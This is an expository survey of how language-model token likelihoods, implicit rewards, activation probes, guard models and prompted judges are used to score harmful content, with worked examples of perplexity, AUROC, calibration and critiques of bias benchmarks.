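# Language Model Likelihoods and Internal Representations as Evaluators of Harmful Content

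## What does it mean to evaluate harm from inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies one piece at a time by sampling from those probabilities. Some people ask chatbots for help with crimes, and chatbots sometimes provide it. Companies that run these systems and researchers who test them therefore need to sort harmful text from harmless text at a volume no human team could read.

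Evaluating harm from inside a language model means using numbers the model computes while producing an output as the harm score. These include the probabilities it assigns to words and the internal vectors from which it derives those probabilities. The model computes them whether or not it has been prompted to judge the text. The usual method relies instead on a written verdict, which an engineer gets by giving a second language model the text and instructions for judging it.

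### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. These vectors are the model's activations, also called hidden states or internal representations. From the last token's vector at the last layer, the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

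$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. To write, the system picks a token from it, appends that token to the text and repeats. To score a text that already exists, one runs the model over it once and looks up the probability of each token that in fact came next. The product of those probabilities is the text's likelihood. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead:

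$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the sum runs over the reply's tokens only, with the prompt as context, which gives $\log p(y \mid x)$. Every extra token can only lower a likelihood, so a fair comparison between texts of different lengths needs an average. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

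$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\log p(x)}{T}\right) = p(x)^{-1/T}$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a likelihood of 1/64, a log-likelihood of about −4.16 and a perplexity of exactly 4, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over four candidates at each step. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. It doesn't measure harm, so a recipe and a ransom note can have the same perplexity.

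### What training does to the numbers

The probabilities depend on how developers trained the model, and training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to obey or refuse requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

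Instruction tuning closes that gap. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training on example requests paired with good answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI added two steps, together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, human labellers ranked several outputs for the same request, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict which output the labellers would prefer. Then the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced, drops the separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of replies, raising the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with a reference copy of the model as the baseline. The comparison with that copy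 defines an "implicit reward".

Safety fine-tuning applies the same tools to harmful requests, using demonstrations of refusals, pairs in which the safe reply is preferred, and rewards for safe behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved from teaching models to refuse according to the intent behind a prompt to scoring the safety of the output, an approach it used for GPT-5. The new reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply therefore receives no reward however helpful it is, while a high-level answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can receive a substantial one. A model trained this way will sometimes answer a dubious request with harmless generalities, so refusal is a weaker sign of whether the request was harmful.

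Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the developers released the model at every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, training the base model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and the later stages took about nine days. The team deliberately mixed instruction data into the late part of base training, so base and tuned models are less distinct than the terms suggest, and a modern base model may not reflect only raw text.

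### The evaluators, their access and their cost

Five kinds of evaluator appear in this field.

| Evaluator | Signal | Access needed | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text likelihood | Probabilities of the text's own tokens | Token probabilities for a supplied text | One pass through the model |
| Next-token score | Probability of a chosen next token, such as "unsafe" or the opening of a refusal | Probabilities of the leading candidates | One pass |
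| Probe | Activations at one or more layers | Model weights | Almost nothing if the model is processing the text anyway |
| Prompted judge | Written verdict of a general model under instructions | Text only | One pass plus the written verdict, often from a large model |
| Guard model | Verdict of a model fine-tuned to classify safety | Text only | One pass of a second model plus a short verdict |

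Which of these an evaluator can use depends first on access to the model, and only then on accuracy. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* that a model with open weights exposes every logit to whoever runs it. Some commercial providers return the log-probabilities of a few top candidates at each position, which is enough to rank a handful of answer options but not to compute perplexity over the full vocabulary. Others return none. Reading activations requires the weights, so in practice only the company that owns a closed model can run a probe on it.

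A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. Probes are appealing because they take little compute. Those in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose activations they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a more than 10,000-fold saving in compute over language-model classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a saving of around a millionfold over mid-sized prompted and fine-tuned models, though its probes detect high-stakes conversations, which need not be harmful. Savings this large depend on the deployed model having already processed the text. Someone who has to run an 8-billion-parameter model only to obtain its activations must count the compute for the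 whole run too.

Judges and guard models do not need access to a language model's internals. In a typical example of a prompted judge, *GradShield* (2026) instructs a GPT model to rate a reply's harmfulness from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit follow-through on a harmful request). Guard models are trained specifically for the task. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on more than 1.19 million labelled samples, and the guard models that *GLiGuard* (2026) uses for comparison have 7 to 27 billion parameters.

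There is no sharp line between asking a model and reading its internals. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes scores from judge models in four ways: the written rating, an average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, the probability of "yes" when the judge is asked whether a reply is good, and a probe on the judge's activations. If a judge gives 60% to the token "4" and 40% to "5", its written rating will most likely be 4 but may well be 5 on another run, while the weighted score is always 4.4. The paper rates the general quality of replies, but the same methods work for a question about harm. The third is a verdict-token probability, like a guard model's probability for "unsafe".

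### Prompt, reply, model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to secretly get into a neighbour's email account, and the chatbot declines. The prompt is harmful and the reply is harmless. If the chatbot had given working instructions, both would be harmful. Neither reply is enough to show whether the model is safe, because that depends on what it does across many requests. An evaluator that correctly judges the prompt, the reply or the model can therefore be useless for judging another of the three.

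*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compares the harmfulness of prompts with that of the replies to them. Annotators at Microsoft labelled 1,250 prompts and their replies separately, on a four-step severity scale. The reply was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally harmful in 36%, and more harmful in 3.2%, or 40 cases. In 32 of those 40, the annotators had marked the prompt entirely safe. Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every severity level, so these figures do not estimate rates in ordinary traffic. Using prompt labels to predict harmful replies would have had a precision of 12.8%, meaning that about seven in eight flagged replies were not harmful, and would have missed 23% of the harmful replies.

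Whether a reply is a refusal is also a separate question from whether it is harmful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a program. A helpful answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a score for the harmfulness of replies cannot distinguish them. Wording can also make a reply seem more harmful than it is. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for harm metrics, includes replies that merely restate the harmful prompt, repeating its alarming words without providing any help.

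Distinguishing a harmful prompt from a harmful response takes extra care with internal signals. Every layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the activations at the end of a polite refusal still carry traces of the request. A probe that flags the refusal as harmful may be detecting the prompt.

Evaluating a whole model produces a rate, such as the "unsafe rate". Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, define it as the share of replies that a judge marks unsafe under a stated set of prompts and settings. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after SFT, rose in the DPO stage, and was 3.9% for the final instruction-tuned version. The rate can also change while the weights stay fixed, as it did when Latif and colleagues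 switched on the reasoning mode of a small Qwen3 model and its unsafe rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The rate therefore describes a model together with its settings, the prompts and the judge.

### Scoring the evaluators

Researchers check an evaluator by comparing its scores with labels they trust. In this invented example, an evaluator has scored ten replies between 0 and 1, and people have labelled four of them harmful.

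| Reply | Score | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | harmful |
| B | 0.90 | harmful |
| C | 0.80 | harmless |
| D | 0.70 | harmful |
| E | 0.60 | harmless |
| F | 0.40 | harmful |
| G | 0.30 | harmless |
| H | 0.20 | harmless |
| I | 0.10 | harmless |
| J | 0.05 | harmless |

To turn scores into decisions, the system needs a threshold, and it flags any item that scores above it. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags replies A to E. These include two of the six harmless replies, C and E, so the false positive rate is 2/6, or 33%. The system misses one of the four harmful replies, F, so the false negative rate is 1/4, or 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 halves the false positive rate to 17% but doubles the false negative rate to 50%. Which threshold is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

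AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores above a randomly drawn harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect evaluator gives 1. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless reply. A and B each score above all six harmless replies, D scores above five and F above four, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

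Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match the actual share of harmful replies. The top five replies have an average score of 0.79, but only 60% of them are harmful, so the evaluator is overconfident there. The bottom five average 0.21, close to the 20% that are harmful. Weighting the two gaps by group size gives an expected calibration error of 0.10. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.875 but lower the top five's average to about 0.40.

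Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the evaluator flags). At the 0.5 threshold, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.67. Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. If one reply in a hundred were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 replies would produce 75 correct flags and 3,300 false ones. An evaluator with a decent AUROC on a balanced test set can therefore be unusable on real traffic just because harm is rarer there.

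### Whose "harmful"?

All of these metrics treat the human label as correct, but people disagree about the labels. Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is unanimity), was 0.72 on whether the reply was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the reply was harmful.

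A written policy narrows the disagreement by listing what counts as harmful, but policies differ. The Qwen team added a third label, "controversial", for content whose status depends on context or on whose rules apply. Their guard model can run in a strict mode that treats controversial items as unsafe or a loose mode that treats them as safe. On prompts from Aegis, a public dataset, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, loose mode scores higher, with 81.3 against 68.8 for strict. The model's weights are the same in both modes, so the people who labelled the two datasets most likely drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The 15-point gap on Aegis is larger than many of the differences between rival guard models.

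Policies also change over time, so the same exchange can be labeled differently under an older policy and a newer one. Under OpenAI's earlier rules on wrongdoing, as Yuan and colleagues describe them, a model was supposed to refuse any request that came too close to seeking advice or instructions. Under the newer rules, the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, and a broad overview of, say, common car theft methods is allowed.

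Probes and guard models get their policy from the labelled examples they are trained on, and a prompted judge gets its policy from its instructions. Safety fine-tuning also gives a model a policy. Ouyang and colleagues stated that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Computing the likelihood of a text under a base model requires no labels, but someone still has to choose the threshold at which a likelihood counts as a warning, and the only way to tell whether a threshold is good is to compare the flagged texts with somebody's labels.

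## Does the probability of a text show how harmful it is?

The simplest way to turn a language model's probabilities into a harm score is to compute a text's perplexity and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a general model assigns the four tokens of an insult common online probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.4. The likelihood is their product, 0.006, and the perplexity is $0.006^{-1/4}$, or about 3.6. Suppose it assigns the four tokens of an unusually worded compliment probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.2, which give a likelihood of 0.00002 and a perplexity of about 15. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would delete the compliment and keep the insult. Reversing the rule would fix this pair, but the filter would then also remove routine thank-you notes, because their wording is predictable too.

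Researchers have tried to use perplexity to evaluate both texts and models. They evaluate a text with a model trained on harmful content, so that low perplexity means the text resembles what the model was trained on. They evaluate a general model by running it on sentences that people have already labelled and checking whether the harmful or the benign ones have lower perplexity.

### Training a model on harmful pages

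Developers who build training data from web pages have to discard many of them. Wenzek and colleagues introduced a method in 2019 in which a small language model trained on Wikipedia scores each page, and developers drop the pages with high perplexity. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model only on pages marked "adult" in OSCAR, a public collection of crawled web text, and flagged new pages with low perplexity. They used an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it using counts from the training text. It is much cruder than a neural network, but it scored a gigabyte of text in about 50 seconds.

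They had tried ordinary classifiers first. The table shows each method's macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) on its own test set, and the share of a gigabyte of OSCAR that the method flagged.

| Method | Macro F1 | Share of OSCAR flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier trained on tweets | 91% | 78.7% |
| FastText classifier trained on tweets | 89% | 74.8% |
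| FastText classifier trained on OSCAR and The Pile | 91% | 65.4% |
| Perplexity below 4.22 | 94% | 0.49% |
| Perplexity below 5.31 | 98% | 0.79% |
| Perplexity below 13.51 | 99% | 1.01% |

OSCAR's existing labels marked only 23 pages in that gigabyte as harmful, so the classifiers were useless there despite their test scores. The third classifier probably learned to tell crawled pages from curated text, because all its harmful examples came from OSCAR and all its harmless ones came from The Pile, a collection that includes Wikipedia, YouTube subtitles and company emails. The perplexity model was trained on no harmless text, so it could not learn that shortcut. But its test set had the same flaw, so its macro F1 of 99% shows that it can tell adult web pages from Wikipedia and emails, which is easier than telling them from other web pages.

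The filter did much worse on new data. It caught all 28 pages already labelled harmful in a file that had supplied some of its training pages, but 4 of 31 in a file that had supplied none. These figures follow the paper's text because its columns for false positives and false negatives appear to be swapped. The filter also flagged about 1,200 pages without a label in each file. Jansen and colleagues count those as newly discovered harm, but without human labels for them, the filter's precision is unknown.

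They attribute the misses to the training pages, which all came from the first 900 files, so the model learned only the kinds of adult content found there. The thresholds suggest that it learned something narrower, because an n-gram model rarely gives new text a perplexity as low as 13. The pages it recognised probably repeated whole phrases from the training set, as mass-produced adult pages often do. An earlier version, trained on 2,634 pages instead of 23,702, had its best threshold at 2,906 and reached a macro F1 of only 78%. Anyone who retrains the model therefore has to find a new threshold.

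### Testing a general model on labelled sentences

The second approach starts with sentences that people have already labelled for harm. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, examined whether pretrained models tend towards demeaning statements about minorities. They used ToxiGen, a set of GPT-3-written sentences about 13 groups, which people had rated from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very harmful). Few of the harmful sentences are openly offensive. The researchers dropped sentences whose annotators disagreed about the target group, which left 6,541, and counted ratings of 4 or 5 as harmful.

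For each sentence they divided the perplexity by the toxicity rating $t$, to give more weight to the worst statements. They then compared every harmful sentence with every benign one. If $X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the perplexities of the $n$ harmful and $m$ benign sentences, the safety score is

$$S = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F\left(\frac{X_i}{t_i},\frac{Y_j}{t_j}\right)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the harmful sentence has the higher value, 0 if it has the lower and ½ for a tie. This is the AUROC of the scaled perplexity. A score of 1 would mean that the model finds every harmful sentence less predictable than every benign one, after scaling.

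All 24 models scored below 0.5 for all 13 groups, with values from 0.173 to 0.497. Hosseini and colleagues call this far worse than an ideal system. Before division by toxicity, however, the average log-perplexity was higher for the harmful sentences than for the benign ones in all seven model families. For GPT-2 the averages were 3.67 and 3.45, or perplexities of about 39 and 32. When the team later applied the score to a dataset without toxicity ratings, they assigned 1 to benign sentences and 2.25 to harmful ones to match the averages in ToxiGen. Dividing GPT-2's perplexities by those numbers gives about 32 for the benign sentences and 17 for the harmful ones, which reverses their order. If the log-perplexities were normally distributed, GPT-2 would score about 0.56 without the division and 0.35 with it.

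So a safety score under 0.5 doesn't show that a model prefers harmful statements. The score might still rank models correctly, but the division affects the ranking too. It lowers the perplexities of harmful sentences by the same factor for every model, which changes the score less for a model whose perplexities vary widely. The two families whose perplexities vary most, RoBERTa and ALBERT, also have the highest safety scores.

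To check their metric, Hosseini and colleagues confirmed that the models gave the test sentences perplexities comparable to those for Wikipedia text. They also recomputed the score on a second dataset, Implicit Hate, and found a correlation of 0.68 with the ToxiGen scores. This correlation is encouraging, but the stand-in ratings of 1 and 2.25 introduce the same division, so differences in spread could produce part of the agreement.

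The third check compared the safety score with other measures of bias against women. Among GPT-type models, the correlations were between −0.35 and 0.20. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that their metric captures implicit hate that the others miss, but a metric that captured nothing would also correlate weakly with the others. Among BERT-type models, the correlation with StereoSet, a stereotype benchmark, was −0.91. They treat this as a disparity, but the two measures may agree, because a high safety score is good and a high StereoSet score usually means more stereotyping.

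A better check is whether the score changes along with what a model writes. Wang and Levy (2024), in *BeanCounter*, continued training two small models on text from company filings, then measured both their safety scores and the toxicity of their output. The share of toxic continuations fell by 33% for Pythia-1.4B and 18% for Phi-1.5. Safety scores rose by 6–21% and 3–7% respectively, with exceptions for four groups (Jewish, Latino, Mexican and physically disabled people). The two measures mostly improved together, but results from only two models are weak evidence.

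### What else changes the score

A text's probability depends on how common its words are, how smoothly it reads, how long it is and what it is about. Harm affects it only through the words and contexts that harmful content occurs with in the training data. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, give an idea of how large the other effects are, although they studied sentiment and not harm. They attached short templates to Chinese reviews and measured average perplexity with a Chinese version of RoBERTa. On one set of film reviews, a template meaning "very pleased" or "not pleased" gave 24.6. Changing "pleased" to "good" hardly affects the meaning, but it raised perplexity by two thirds, to 40.9. A nonsense template about colours gave 71.0. On shopping reviews, the first template gave 14.1.

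Correcting a text's probability for its length is difficult. Perplexity averages over tokens so that long texts don't look improbable just because they are long, but Lu and colleagues found that it then favoured longer sentences. They suspected that dividing by length caused this. Another likely cause is that a longer text gives the model more context for each prediction. They kept only sentences of 14 or 15 words to avoid the problem, which works in an experiment but not in a filter that has to accept text of any length.

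Bayes' rule shows what a single perplexity leaves out. The log-odds that a text $x$ is harmful are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \log p(x\mid \text{harmful}) - \log p(x\mid \text{harmless}) + \log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

A model trained on harmful pages estimates only the first term on the right. Suppose it gives a page about beekeeping a log-likelihood of −900. That number alone is hard to interpret, because beekeeping vocabulary is rare and the page may be long. If a similar model trained on harmless pages gives −850, the difference of −50 is strong evidence that the page is harmless, and most of the effect of rare words and length has cancelled out. This cancellation works only if the two training sets differ in harm and little else. If the harmful set were adult web pages and the harmless set were Wikipedia, the difference would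 mostly measure style. The last term accounts for how rare harm is on the open web.

Researchers who study stereotypes use matched pairs instead. They compare two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women often struggle to repay loans" and "Men often struggle to repay loans". Topic, length and style are then nearly identical. The words "women" and "men" still have different frequencies, so the usual method, which comes from a 2020 benchmark called CrowS-Pairs, scores only the tokens the sentences share:

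$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log P(u \mid U_{\setminus u}, M)$$

Here $U$ is the set of shared tokens, $M$ is the set of changed tokens, and $U_{\setminus u}$ is the set of shared tokens except $u$. The model predicts each shared token in turn from the rest of the sentence. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher, and 50% is ideal.

Even this leaves some noise from wording, because the changed word is still part of the context. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, found this in WinoQueer, a set of 46,036 pairs built from stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people reported in a survey. The most extreme score differences often involved sentences with the word "cis", probably because the models had rarely seen it. They also used mutual information to measure how much features of the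 test revealed about the size of the score difference. Whether the comparison group was "straight" revealed as much as whether the model had received extra training on tweets from the LGBTQ+ community to reduce its bias (0.025 for both).

### Do probability-based scores predict what a model does?

The main objection to using token probabilities is that they are so far from the way people use language models that they may not predict harm in use. Two groups, led by Delobelle and Kaneko, raised this objection in 2022, and Felkner and colleagues summarise it. Separately, a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues found that many of the test pairs are ambiguous or make no sense. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the creators of CrowS-Pairs now advise against using it. Drawing on an earlier survey, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) treats measures based on generated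 text as the most reliable but keeps probability-based ones because they still offer some insight.

One response is to replace token probabilities with a more realistic task. Felkner and colleagues turned WinoQueer into a test of textual entailment, in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "Riley is just confused" follows from "Riley is nonbinary". The correct answer is always "neutral", because a person's identity is no evidence for the stereotype. Both versions of the test used the same stereotypes, so any disagreement between their results had to come from the method of measurement.

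The two measures disagreed badly. Across six BERT and RoBERTa models, each tested in its original form and after two kinds of training to reduce bias, one score explained at most a third of the variation in the other ($R^2 \leq 0.328$). For the large cased version of BERT, further training on news about LGBTQ+ people lowered the token-probability score from 70.7 to 58.5, an apparent improvement, but raised the entailment score from 63.2 to 79.5.

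Entailment seemed better than token probabilities at finding leftover bias for some stereotypes, including those about drug use, but its scores were unstable. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning the entailment probabilities into a bias score, and only five of the 28 possible pairings had an $R^2$ above 0.5. Each model also needed fine-tuning on about 400,000 examples before it could do the task, so the entailment test measured a slightly different model. They conclude that neither metric is better in all cases and recommend using both, along with tests of the finished application. Their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current models.

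Neither of those measures shows what a model does when someone uses it. Studies of models in use have had mixed results, which Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. Some found weak or negligible correlations between a model's measured bias and its later behavior when developers fine-tuned it for a task after the measurement. Others found stronger correlations when they prompted the model directly or had it write summaries. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, since it can overwrite the associations that the test measured.

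Arzaghi and colleagues then tested this more directly by changing the probabilities and checking whether decisions changed too. They asked models questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the options. They rescaled the two answer probabilities to add up to 1 and took the absolute difference as the bias. If a model gives "women" 0.03 and "men" 0.02, these become 0.6 and 0.4, and the gap is 0.2. They trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 to shrink the gap, with a penalty for changing the models' behaviour on neutral prompts. They then used the models to make predictions from records about people, including credit and employment data. In most settings, predictions were fairer between men and women when the gap was smaller, and accuracy did not drop significantly.

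An intervention like this is better evidence than a correlation, and it counts against the view that these probabilities are unrelated to behaviour. The training may still have made decisions fairer in some way other than by changing the gap. The model was also classifying people from tables of data, so the result doesn't settle whether a probability gap predicts what a chatbot will write.

Probability-based scores have the practical advantage of being steadier. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B that it was, for example, a woman or a refugee and gave it multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy varied less when they chose its answer by log-likelihood than when they let it write the answer, with an average standard deviation of 0.013 against 0.020. But a steady measure can still fail to detect harm. They tested four other models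 only through written answers, and almost none of the differences in exam accuracy were significant. Yet the same models gave significantly different salary advice to different kinds of people in 111 of 400 comparisons. In those tests, the choice of task mattered far more than measurement noise.

### Stereotype scores in 2026

Researchers continue to score stereotypes by probability, now in more languages. In *Safety Alignment Illusion*, Bhatnagar (2026) wrote fill-in-the-blank prompts about caste, religion, region and other aspects of Indian society in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Bhatnagar measured the bias of six open models on each prompt as the loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) on the anti-stereotypical completion minus the loss on the stereotypical one. Bhatnagar set negative differences to zero before averaging, so that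 preferences for the anti-stereotype would not cancel out preferences for the stereotype.

Bhatnagar concludes that safety training protects English speakers better than speakers of Indian languages, but the averages barely support this. Bengali had the highest average (1.46) and Hinglish the lowest (1.30). English was third at 1.40, above Marathi and Tamil. English differed from all five other languages in statistical tests, but the overall effect of language was tiny (0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1). The tests appear to use the raw differences instead of the clipped ones, which may explain why their results don't match the averages.

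Clipping also makes an unbiased model look biased. If a model favours the stereotype by 2 on half the prompts and the anti-stereotype by 2 on the other half, its true average is zero, but its clipped average is 1.0, which counts as "moderate bias" on Bhatnagar's scale. Any noise therefore raises the score, and noise may well differ between languages. Tokenizers built mainly for English split Bengali or Tamil words into many more pieces, so loss per token is not comparable across languages.

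The comparison also cannot show that safety training is the cause of the language gap. One of the six models, GPT-2, was released before developers applied safety fine-tuning to chatbots, and differences in the amount of pretraining text could produce a gap without any safety training. Testing the explanation would require running the same prompts on each model before and after its safety training.

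## What does safety fine-tuning do to the probabilities of harmful and safe replies?

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which may make a refusal more probable than a harmful answer to the same request. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of safety training as making the model give the safer of two replies to a prompt the higher probability. If training achieved this, anyone with access to the token probabilities could identify the more harmful reply by its lower likelihood, without training a classifier or prompting a judge.

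Even after tuning, a model often assigns a higher likelihood to a harmful reply than to a safe one. Preference training shifts each reply's probability from its starting value, so a harmful reply that started out much more probable can remain more probable. The size of the shift is a better score than the likelihood itself, but it also has problems.

### The implicit reward

RLHF and DPO have the same objective. Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward that is high for good replies $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers want a model $\pi$ that earns a high average reward without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning:

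$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over replies sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models are identical, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises distance. Writing out the KL term and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right)$$

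where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best model is the one that brings the last KL term to zero, which is $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

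The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which takes one pass through each of the two models to compute. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But comparing two replies to the same prompt doesn't require it, since $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

The term that depends only on the prompt does not cancel when replies to different prompts are compared, so an implicit reward shows only how a reply compares with the others that the reference model might have given to the same prompt. In an example with $\beta=1$, two prompts each have only two possible replies, and the reference model gives both replies equal probability. For the first prompt, the rewards are +1 for a harmless reply and −1 for a harmful one. For the second, they are −1 and −3, because both replies are harmful and one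 is worse. After ideal training, the better reply to each prompt has a probability of 0.88 and the worse one 0.12. The implicit rewards are therefore +0.57 and −1.43 for both prompts, and the less harmful reply to the second prompt gets the same score as the harmless reply to the first.

A reference model that is already safe causes a similar problem. If it gives a particular refusal a probability of 0.9, training can raise the log-probability by at most 0.105, so even an excellent refusal gets an implicit reward near zero. A filter with one threshold for all prompts would make errors for both reasons.

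The implicit reward can correctly rank replies to the same prompt even when raw likelihood ranks them incorrectly. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes of training with $\beta=0.1$ on a pair in which the refusal is the preferred reply.

| Outcome | Reply | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | −40 | −32 | +0.8 |
| 1 | Harmful reply | −20 | −26 | −0.6 |
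| 2 | Refusal | −40 | −42 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Harmful reply | −20 | −35 | −1.5 |
| 2 | Another harmful reply, not in the training data | −24 | −18 | +0.6 |

In the first outcome, training worked as intended, and the implicit reward is higher for the refusal than for the harmful reply. However, the raw likelihood of the harmful reply is still about 400 times that of the refusal, down from about 485 million times before training.

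The model may still refuse the harmful request most of the time. Both texts have tiny probabilities, as any specific text of that length does, and a model can word a refusal in thousands of ways. Its behavior depends on the total probability of all refusals compared with that of all harmful replies, and comparing one text from each group gives little information about those totals.

In the second outcome, both replies in the training pair became less likely. The implicit rewards still rank the pair correctly, and the gap between them is almost as large as before (1.3 against 1.4). But probabilities add up to 1, so other replies must have become more likely. Here one of them is a harmful reply that was not in the training data, and its implicit reward is higher than the refusal's.

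### Ranking accuracy

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the higher likelihood to the reply that raters preferred. Most preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The next table shows results on test pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset, with likelihoods adjusted for reply length.

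| Model | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base and Chat) | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 7B (base and IT) | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| Tulu 2 7B (without and with DPO) | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT and DPO) | 49.5% | 50.9% |

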